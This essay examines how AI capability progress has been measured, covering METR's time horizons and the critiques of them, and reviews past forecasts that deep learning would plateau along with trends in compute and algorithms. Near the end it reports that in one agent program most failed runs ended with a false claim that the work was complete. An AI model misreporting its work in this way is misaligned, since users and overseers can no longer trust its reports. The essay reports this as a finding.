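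METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

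log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time. The number α is higher for more capable agents, and β describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. A colleague who already knows the code would often be quicker.

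METR's estimates of the doubling time have become shorter:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023, in the January 2026 revision | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Update of 20 November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The estimates in the table cover different years, and METR changed the set of tasks between them. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks and found that the trend was sensitive to the mix. But a few individual results also suggest that the pace changed. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 and four minutes for GPT-4, which came out four years later, so it doubled roughly every seven months. It then rose to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling time of under five months.

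The speed-up was already visible in 2025, though it was smaller than some people had expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the horizon doubled every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He had thought that large increases in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, without a very large jump.

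A few months later, in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The long-run trend alone implied a little under 20. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered her forecast much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was that wide because the model had solved so many of the tasks that few remained to measure its limit.

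METR's benchmark was saturating like the others. In the January revision, people had timed only five of its 31 longest tasks, and the other times were estimates. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. A month later, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

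In their 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the record with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. They give a doubling time of 3.6 months.

A test in which models must answer without writing out intermediate steps supports the view that reasoning models account for much of the recent speed. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the time horizon under this restriction doubled about once a year, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days, and was only about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The questions differ from METR's, so the minutes are not directly comparable, but the slower growth fits Epoch AI's finding of two separate trends.

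### Weaker judgement

In its November update, METR also tested models on work that no program can score quickly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

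Models were improving even at evaluation design. METR calls the level reached by recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. METR has no doubling time for this kind of work, and Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

This weakness matters for extrapolation because the missing ability is an important part of research. The choice of a new research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, so there is little quick feedback for a model to learn from. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short on them. It is unclear how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are harder to check.

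### Disputes about the measurements

METR's chart has been unusually influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have shared it as evidence that AI may soon replace much office work, but objects that the tasks behind it are unrealistic. Other critics have focused on the statistics.

METR assumes in its formula that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimating the relationship without fixing its shape in advance. The relationship was close to a straight line overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for the AIs than one that takes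 a few minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look equal on METR's chart.

The revised curves predicted successes and failures better than the standard method did on all 12 scores used in the comparison. The largest corrections affected systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range that includes GPT-4.

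Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their statistical model does not use release dates. When they plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. The flat region therefore probably did not cause the bend in 2024. The chart looks like a good record of ability, but its scale in minutes seems less reliable.

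The relationship between human time and difficulty could also flatten again, or become steeper, for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours their data covered. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success in video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

The human times are another weak point because METR treats them as exact, even when they come from a few successful attempts or an expert's guess. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of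 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time holds up because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the 131-day pace. The slope would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, though we can't check this with the published data. An ordinary professional would then need more time for those tasks than METR recorded, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR estimates.

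A more basic objection is that AI capability has no natural scale. Ten degrees is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that equal increases in ECI or in hours of human work are equal increases in capability. If hours were the right scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about 12, would be larger than all earlier progress combined. ECI rose gradually over the same months, even though the two measures rank models in much the same order.

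ECI relates ability to benchmark scores with a logistic function, so on every benchmark it treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped functions might fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. People also design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If benchmark design changed around 2024, that could have changed the trend in both measures, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence of acceleration.

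A comparison within ECI addresses part of this objection. OpenAI's reasoning models rose from 135.2 in September 2024 to 142.3 in December. The best models without reasoning training rose from 134.1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in October 2024 to 137.4 (GPT-4.1) in April 2025. Both groups passed through the same short stretch of the scale, so a distortion there would have affected both. Reasoning models seem to have improved faster, at least on benchmarks, but ECI doesn't measure whether they became more useful at the same rate.

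### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that progress did not keep to the early pace. In November he compared the extrapolated time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well their models handle real work inside the companies. METR's tasks were too short to measure the newest models, so he estimated their horizons from ECI scores. His estimate for the best model available on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

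Much of that difference comes from comparing different models. When Naam used the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, which are still very large. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

Naam responds to three criticisms: ECI may be a poor basis for the estimate, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the horizon measured at 80% success, but a 50% horizon is much less sensitive to them. If a fifth of the requests are impossible because of missing information or a broken system, even a perfect model can succeed on at most 80% of them, and its measured 80% horizon could be tiny.

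*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

METR itself had warned that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do considerably worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Naam's evidence quantifies that gap and is a strong reason not to treat the time horizon as the length of job that an office can hand over to an agent. His claim about the rate of growth has less support, because four months is a short record and staff may give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

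### Reliability and self-driving cars

A model can have a long 50% horizon and still be unreliable. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. Extending the same fitted curve to 99% gives about nine seconds, though this is only an illustration because the curve is least trustworthy at its ends. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could determine the result.

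Progress on self-driving cars was slower than forecast. The promised dates ran from 2018 to 2021. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Ford was supposed to have its cars in service in 2021, but its partner Argo AI closed in 2022. General Motors stopped funding robotaxi work at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, after a serious accident in San Francisco the year before.

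By 2025 Waymo was operating in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and in April of that year it reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Driverless taxis had become a real business about four years after the last of the promised dates. But ten years after Elon Musk's two-year forecast, privately owned Teslas still required a driver to watch the road.

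## How have predictions of a plateau fared?

Sceptics were right that driverless cars would be late. Many also predicted that deep learning as a whole would stall, or that investors would lose interest in it. Such predictions have appeared regularly since 2016, and none has come true so far, although the two from 2026 are too recent to judge. Most started from an accurate observation about one method, benchmark or product.

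### Hanson's pipes

In 2016 the economist Robin Hanson argued in *This AI boom will also bust* that deep learning would produce spectacular demonstrations but modest economic gains. He compared it to an invention that improves only the very largest pipes, when most of the value of pipes lies in small ones. Because deep learning needed plenty of data and skilled staff, he thought it suited only a few very large prediction problems. He expected most firms to get more from cleaning up their data and applying linear regression, a much simpler statistical method.

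Hanson also described what he would expect to see if he were wrong. Two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne, had estimated in 2013 that computers put 47% of American jobs at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. If deep learning were the start of a change that large, Hanson wrote, firms should already be having extraordinary success with it and earning large new revenues in many areas. But he was hearing that most attempts to use it produced less value than older methods would have. He concluded that, insofar as the boom rested on hopes of such a change, it "must soon bust".

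The AI boom did not bust soon, largely because the technology changed. In a discussion of *This AI boom will also bust* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether deep learning would bust or give way to more general designs that needed less supervision and less data. The second possibility proved right about supervision. Language models learn from ordinary, unlabelled text, and a firm can use one without any training data of its own.

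Hanson also argued from history. In *This Time Isn't Different*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that booms in automation had come every few decades for centuries. He pointed out that the usual reasons for expecting more this time (cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data) had applied to most earlier booms too. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away. This kind of history is a useful check on enthusiasm, but it is no basis for predicting when a boom will end or how far the technology will get first.

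### Marcus's wall

At the start of 2018, Marcus suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall. He quoted François Chollet, a Google researcher, who had written a few weeks earlier that vision and speech had "entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". The last ImageNet scores fit that description. But Marcus argued mainly from a list of ten weaknesses, and concluded that deep learning would have to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence.

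One weakness was the need for huge numbers of examples. Marcus defined a "schmister" as a sister over 10 and under 21. A person who hears this definition can use the word at once, but deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. A second weakness was shallow understanding. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested 16 question-answering systems on short passages. When they inserted misleading sentences, such as an invented result from a different football game, average accuracy dropped from 75% to 36%.

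If deep learning had reached a plateau, larger networks should have kept failing to learn words from their definitions. The schmister problem lasted about two and a half years, until OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. Its researchers gave the model definitions of invented words and asked for a sentence using each one, and the model generally used them correctly. The ability came from training a much larger network on much more text. But this only moved the need for data to an earlier stage, because GPT-3 could learn a word from one definition only after training on some 300 billion words and word fragments.

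Marcus has a fair point about the other techniques. Today's agents run programs, search the web and submit proofs to proof-checking software, and this combination is closer to what he recommended than a network alone. But the network still chooses which program to write or which proof to try, and it should not have improved as much as it has since 2018 if deep learning had hit a wall.

### Piekniewski's AI winter

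Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, went further and argued that slowing progress was about to end the investment boom. He published *AI winter is well on its way* on his blog on 28 May 2018, and VentureBeat (2018) republished it.

Part of his evidence was that leading researchers had become less vocal. He counted tweets by Andrew Ng, who averaged 0.80 a day in 2016, 0.67 in 2017 and 0.26 in 2018 up to 24 May. But Ng's rate had also dropped to 0.32 in 2015, just before his busiest year on Twitter and AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. The 2018 figure amounts to about 38 tweets in 144 days, eight fewer than at the 2015 rate, and such a small difference in one person's tweets is no evidence about a whole field.

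Piekniewski's argument about compute was more serious. OpenAI had just published a chart showing that the compute used to train well-known systems had grown about 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. Piekniewski pointed out that image classifiers had nearly stopped improving at 100 times AlexNet's compute. Xception, a newer design from Google, only slightly beat its predecessor. The latest points on the chart were game-playing systems, which could use so much compute because simulators generated as much data as they needed. He concluded that extra compute helped little without about ten times more data, and that in practice only simulated games could supply that much.

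Piekniewski was right about image classifiers, and right that compute is of little use without data. But OpenAI's chart plotted compute against dates, not performance, so it could not show whether returns were falling. His evidence of falling returns came from ImageNet, where there was little left to gain. He also overlooked written text, a huge source of data outside games. Two weeks after his post, OpenAI published the first GPT model, which was trained on about 7,000 unpublished books.

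Piekniewski asked whether an AlexNet a thousand times bigger would give qualitatively better results, and answered "Apparently not". Two years later GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as AlexNet. It was a transformer, not an enlarged AlexNet, so he was correct that progress would depend on new designs as well as size.

His evidence on self-driving cars has held up best. California's official figures showed that cars using Nvidia's system could not go ten miles without a human driver having to take over. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software had failed for several seconds to settle on a classification of what was in front of it. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* that interventions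 by safety drivers would have to fall by more than 60% every year for cars to be safe enough by the early 2020s. They actually fell by about 20% in some years and less than 10% in others. A tenfold improvement takes two and a half years at 60% a year, and more than ten years at 20%.

Progress on driverless cars was a poor guide to progress in the rest of the field, though. A driverless car has to be right almost every time without help, whereas a translation or a draft of a program is useful even if someone has to correct it.

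Piekniewski's evidence that corporate interest was fading was weak. Yann LeCun had moved from head of research at Facebook to chief AI scientist, and prominent researchers were meeting officials in Canada and France, which Piekniewski thought they were doing to secure grants. Neither fact shows that a company was spending less. He also complained that DeepMind had produced nothing breathtaking since AlphaGo Zero, whose methods he thought useful only for games. That December, DeepMind's AlphaFold won a contest for predicting the shapes of proteins, and a later version earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

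In *AI winter addendum*, written a week after the original post, Piekniewski predicted that each death caused by a self-driving car, and each start-up that quietly closed, would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. New companies would lose funding first. Existing investors would keep promoting the technology while they tried to sell their shares, and the winter would become official only when nobody was left to buy them.

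Taken literally, his claim implies that only one investor in 1,024 would remain after ten such events. He presumably meant it loosely, but even then it assumes that investors judge AI as a whole. They turned out to be more selective. Worldwide funding for AI start-ups was still rising steeply in 2021, after the first promised dates for driverless cars had passed.

The forecast was also very hard to refute. In *AI winter*, an update that October, Piekniewski reported that the NIPS research conference had sold out within minutes, but argued that this did not contradict his forecast because hype is "a lagging indicator". That reasoning would have let him count low attendance as support for his forecast without counting high attendance against it. He gave no date, and compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come at some point but impossible to time. Unlike most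 other forecasters, though, he promised to review his claims periodically.

### The plateaus of 2020 and 2022

Talk of a plateau spread at the end of 2019. According to Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* (2019), panellists at a leading AI conference thought the field was already cooling. In January 2020 the BBC asked researchers whether an AI winter was near, and *So Is an AI Winter Really Coming This Time?*, also from Mind Matters, quotes some of their answers. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University spoke of "a general feeling of plateau". Marcus saw a growing realisation that current techniques could advance the field only so far.

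These reports described a mood and were not based on measurements, and their timing was unlucky. Later that month, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models, which pointed to steady gains from larger models. GPT-3 followed in May.

*Another AI winter*, a LessWrong post from the same winter, was more careful and did better. It began from Hanson's view that this boom resembled earlier ones. It gave a 10% chance of a clear decline in AI over the next five years or so, a 40% chance of a clear absence of decline and a 50% chance of an ambiguous result. It also offered a bet that researchers would spend more on compute in 2024 than in 2019, which they did. The post was wrong that compute had been growing too fast to continue, which it said "almost guarantees" slower progress. The compute used for frontier models kept multiplying.

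The post also shows how easily people turn a question into a prediction. It first reported that Hanson had predicted a 20% fall in DeepMind's staff within a year. Hanson replied that he had only proposed the question for a conference audience to forecast, because anyone could check the answer after a year and it would bear on his other arguments.

Marcus returned to the subject in March 2022 with the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. This time he argued against the belief that models would keep improving as they grew. He wrote that the scaling laws, like Moore's law, might not last, and objected that they measured next-word prediction rather than understanding. ChatGPT appeared eight months after the essay and GPT-4 a year after it. GPT-4 scored about 7 points above GPT-3.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though both estimates are uncertain. Progress on the index did slow,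 but not until a year after the essay, and it picked up again from April 2024.

### Pre-training and GPT-5

The reports of late 2024 were based on better information. In November, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading laboratories were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger runs of pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was reportedly a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

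Later results largely support this for pre-training, since models without reasoning training improved much more slowly on the capabilities index than reasoning models did. But progress did not plateau overall, because companies could already improve their models by training them to reason. OpenAI had released o1-preview two months before the reports, and the Reuters article itself described reasoning as the new direction.

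The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 prompted another round of doubt. Many users were disappointed, and some persuaded OpenAI to bring back an older model. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and The New Yorker asked what would follow if AI didn't get much better.

How disappointing GPT-5 was depends on which model it is compared with. On the capabilities index, it scored 24 points above GPT-4, which was 29 months old, but only 3 points above o3, which OpenAI had released in April. Both gains work out at about 10 points a year. Frequent releases had divided a large improvement into small steps. Still, that rate was below the recent trend of about 15 points a year, which gives the sceptics some support, although the uncertainty in o3's score is large enough to explain the difference.

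Within six months, Gemini 3 Pro had set a new record on the index and Claude Opus 4.6 had set one on METR's time horizon. These results counted against the predictions of a plateau, which a run of further weak releases would have supported.

### Two arguments from 2026

The technology critic Ed Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Slowing Down*, argued in June that the industry could not survive a slowdown, because it needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030. He put the cost of 190 gigawatts of planned data centres at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, using an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt. Those figures actually give a total of $15 trillion to $19 trillion. Lenders would have to provide $500 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he estimated that they were providing barely $250 billion. Anthropic alone had committed about $375 billion to computing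 and chips, and he wrote that it could pay only if it reached its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029.

Companies often cancel or delay planned data centres, so the largest of these totals is an upper estimate. The financing problem is still real, and its deadlines are years away. If funding failed, the result would be an AI winter, not a plateau. METR's November update, five months after Zitron wrote, showed no sign of the technology slowing.

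An earlier financial forecast has already failed. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two people who write as Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) agreed that a crash would mean at least two of three things happening by the end of 2026: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter in which Nvidia's data centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. Remmelt staked $5,000 on a crash against $25,000, a bet that breaks even if the chance of a crash is one in six. Both AI companies went far past those revenues. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts growth in 2025 at 200–300% for OpenAI and about 800% for Anthropic. The thresholds were so low, however, that the bet would have missed a downturn milder than outright collapse.

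The other argument comes from AI100, a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Its third report appeared on 10 November 2026. According to the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the report's main technical claim is that scaling, or building systems with ever more compute and data, produced the chief advances of the past five years but is now running short of new high-quality data, and that the compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

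That forecast is about where progress will come from, and the panel did not predict a plateau. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve takeaways. One is that limits on data and compute are moving the frontier towards reasoning and "inference-time compute", the compute a model uses while answering. Another is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and, if that pace continues, the next five should be just as surprising. The shift to reasoning had begun two years before the report came out, so on this point the report describes a change already under way. The claim that scaling itself is ending is newer, and a few weeks are not enough to test it.

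The panel has some reason for caution, since its predecessors underestimated progress. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announced a talk in which the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, would ask why the field's insiders in 2021 underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

The report also supports part of Hanson's argument from ten years earlier. The panel found that AI's economic impact does not yet appear in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way". Hanson expected the boom to end for that reason, but investors kept buying, and Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the US stock market's gains in 2025.

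### From one flat curve to a whole field

Chollet and Piekniewski were right about image recognition, and the reports of 2024 were right about pre-training. In both cases the next large gains came from elsewhere. When one approach stops producing gains, researchers and money can move to others, so the whole field reaches a plateau only if those also fail to produce large gains. A forecaster who tracks a single approach will see its progress flatten every few years, even if overall progress is steady.

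When one source of gains runs out, another won't necessarily replace it. Language models took over from image recognition as the main source of gains, and reasoning models then took over from larger pre-training, but two such changes are little evidence that a third will follow.

The predictions are hard to score because they lack dates. Piekniewski's prediction of an AI winter, for example, can never be proved wrong, because the winter could always come later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a better approach by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robotics and space travel on 1 January 2018 and promising to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) is the fifth review.

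### The sceptics' reply

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) concludes that progress has overtaken every predicted plateau so far, but accepts that one could still come. Sceptics can reasonably say that the failed predictions prove less than they seem to, because every prediction of an earlier stall would also have failed if progress were going to stall in 2028. The failures do discredit some kinds of evidence, such as a single flat benchmark or pessimism at a conference, but they have much less bearing on a forecast based on a measured limit. For example, one projection the paper cites has training using up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

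Sceptics can also point to weaknesses they identified early that lasted for years. But old test results are a poor guide to which of these weaknesses remain. Gusev and Bernal Neira looked for tests that researchers had repeated on later models. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, no model scored above 21% in 2024, but one released in late 2025 reached 78%. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% sixteen months later. They infer that a failure is evidence only about the model tested, on the date of the test.

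This is sensible advice for anyone deciding whether to try a new model, but it is too generous as a rule for judging progress, because no single failure could count as evidence of a plateau. The useful evidence is a series of models that fail at the same task, but Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results for several of the tests they describe.

Some of the old weaknesses have gone, including the inability to learn a word from its definition. Deep learning still needs a lot of data, which is now one of the AI100 panel's reasons for thinking that scaling is near its limits. Models' abilities are also still uneven, though the gaps are shrinking fast. Terminal-Bench Science contains 70 tasks from real scientific work, such as analysing data and running simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, completed 22% of them, and GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, completed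 65%.

False reports of success are harder to judge. On a 2026 benchmark of 97 scientific workflows, the best systems finished only 20. In one widely used agent program, three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Those runs used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so they don't show whether the newest models do the same.

The clearest remaining weakness is poor judgement on work that software cannot check, which METR still found in its November 2026 tests. Marcus also listed trouble with open-ended inference among deep learning's weaknesses in 2018.

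## What drove the gains, and can those drivers keep growing?

A forecast of a plateau is more convincing if it rests on a measured limit to one of the inputs that progress has depended on. The most important inputs are training compute, better algorithms, data and researchers' labour. Compute has grown the fastest since 2012, mostly because companies kept spending more on it. AI systems have recently begun to do a noticeable share of the research work.

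Compute and algorithms multiply each other, so forecasters often combine them:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A method that reaches the same score with half the arithmetic is worth as much as twice the hardware.

### Training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated how much arithmetic went into training 123 notable systems, the oldest from 1952. They found three different rates of growth:

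| Era | Systems | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21 months | 17–29 |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Very large models, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

Until 2010, training compute grew about as fast as Moore's law, mostly because newer computers gave researchers more compute for the same money. After that, researchers also bought more computers. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020, later revised) traces this change in image recognition. Moving to graphics chips had made training about 35 times faster by 2012, but this was a one-time gain. AlexNet then trained on two chips for five to six days, a 2017 network on eight for more than ten days, and a 2020 network on 2,048 processor cores for eleven days. When compute grows because researchers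 use more processors for longer, costs rise almost as fast.

The third era began with AlphaGo, when a few large companies started training models with roughly 100 times the compute of ordinary ones. Sevilla and colleagues decided which models belonged to this group after looking at the data, and they aren't confident that the division is real.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that compute for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which produced the 300,000-fold growth that Piekniewski discussed. This rate is much faster than the later estimate, partly because of the end points. AlexNet was on the ordinary trend and AlphaGo Zero was among the very large models, so the growth between them includes the hundredfold jump. Without the jump, compute grew about 3,000-fold over those five years, or one doubling every 5.4 months.

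Compute stopped doubling every 3.4 months almost as soon as OpenAI published that rate. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier, rather than the roughly 450 times implied by the trend.

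Capabilities kept rising through those years, which included GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold, even though the compute record for the largest training run in any field had stalled. This doesn't mean that compute had stopped mattering, because the record for language models was rising faster than ever. AlphaGo Zero had used its compute on a board game, and OpenAI now used a similar amount on language, where earlier models had been tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before.

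Growth at the top later resumed. Sarma and colleagues report a four- to sixfold increase per year, which means a doubling every five to six months. A forecaster in 2018 would have done badly by extrapolating OpenAI's trend, but fairly well with the slower trend that Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022.

### Better algorithms

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured algorithmic progress by using open-source versions of published networks to find the least compute needed to match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet. That amount fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Hardware that doubled its value for money every two years would have cut the cost by a factor of only 11 over the same period.

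"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" found that the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate network than AlexNet, fell at a similar rate to the compute needed to match AlexNet. It found faster gains over shorter periods in other fields. The transformer beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero one year later with an eighth of the compute.

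Hernandez and Brown warned that they had few data points, all from tasks that had attracted heavy investment. Their figure of 44 is too low in one respect, because it leaves out the initial gain when a new method makes a task possible, though the task may still take a lot of compute. On the other hand, the figure counts only the final training run, not the compute used to search for a good design.

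Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given quality of next-word prediction had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. They put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at roughly 22,000-fold. In 2025 an MIT team that included Neil Thompson removed some of the period's main innovations from small models, one at a time, and found that they explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run.

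A university with a small budget therefore gained far less from those eleven years of research than a large company did. For the same reason, algorithmic progress would probably slow if compute stopped growing.

The estimates for 2026 come from one company, Anthropic. Cotra (2026) infers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithmic efficiency there is improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

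The older rates give a rough idea of how much each driver contributed. During the ImageNet years, compute grew about 4.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.7-fold, so compute supplied roughly three quarters of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. For language models, with compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency doubling every eight months, compute's share is about 60%. With better algorithms alone, progress would have been less than half as fast in both periods.

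### Diminishing returns

Thompson and colleagues searched 1,527 papers for results and computing costs. Most papers didn't report enough detail, but 80 ImageNet models did, and to these they fitted a power law:

log(1/error) = α + β × log(compute)

The estimate of β was about 0.08. In a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies the error by the same factor. The error here is top-1 error, which counts only a program's first guess and is therefore higher than the contest's top-5 error. For a system that starts at 20%, the formula gives:

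| Compute | Error |
|---|---|
| Starting amount | 20% |
| 10 times | 16.6% |
| 100 times | 13.8% |
| 1,000 times | 11.5% |
| 5,800 times | 10% |
| 34 million times | 5% |

Halving the error takes about 5,800 times as much compute, with a 95% interval of 1,500 to 17,500. If compute grows fivefold every year, the error halves about every five and a half years. Error can therefore fall steadily on a logarithmic chart despite very poor returns on spending, as long as spending keeps multiplying.

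In theory, the compute needed could be much lower. Prediction error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. If the network also becomes four times as large to make use of them, total compute rises 16-fold. Thompson and colleagues concluded from the gap between 16-fold and 5,800-fold that there was room for much more efficient methods.

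They had already found some improvement of this kind. When they included the year in the regression, error fell by about 5% a year with compute held constant. That has the same effect as using about 2.2 times as much compute each year, a little more than OpenAI's figure for AlexNet implies.

The 2020 version of the paper extended the curve to an error of 5% and put the cost at about $100 billion. Nobody has spent that much on an image classifier, so the projection can only be tested indirectly. The best system in the revised version, Google's CoCa from 2022, had an error of 9%. On the paper's curve, going from 9% to 5% should take (9/5)^12.5, or about 1,550, times as much compute. If reaching 5% costs $100 billion, reaching 9% should have cost about $65 million.

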